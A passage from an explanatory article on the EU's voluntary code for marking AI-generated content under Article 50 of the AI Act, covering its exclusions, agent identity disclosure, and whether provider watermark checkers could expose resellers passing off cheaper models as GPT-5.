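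According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the code is voluntary and adds no duties beyond those in the Act. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories to the providers' section. Its list of 18 November does not include Amazon. A company that doesn't sign must still obey Article 50 and show by other means that it does.

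Much of what API customers buy is outside the marking duty. The guidelines exclude source code, very short outputs, a model's intermediate reasoning, and messages that pass only between machines. A company that uses a model to write software could therefore lawfully receive thousands of unmarked responses a day.

The guidelines come closer to verified identity when they discuss AI agents, under a separate duty in Article 50(1) to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. An agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. The European Commission suggests that electronic certificates in a digital wallet could verify an agent's identity and authority. The certificates would identify the agent and the person or company behind it, but both identities could stay the same if the company changed the underlying model.

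Ansari reviewed three other AI rules: the EU's threshold for especially powerful models, a similar American reporting rule that is no longer in force, and the United Kingdom's emerging code. All three depend on how much computation was used to train a model, and none requires anything of the provider when the model answers a request.

The marking rules could still help a reseller's customers a little. Providers that follow the code have to offer a tool, generally free, that checks whether their own system generated a text. If OpenAI's tool didn't recognise a long answer that a reseller had sold as GPT-5's, the customer would have a reason to investigate. But the legal duty falls on whoever provides the finished AI system, which may be a company that builds on OpenAI's API, so text straight from the API might carry no watermark. Rewording can also weaken a watermark. If OpenAI used the same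 watermark for all its models, the tool couldn't distinguish GPT-5 from GPT-5-mini.
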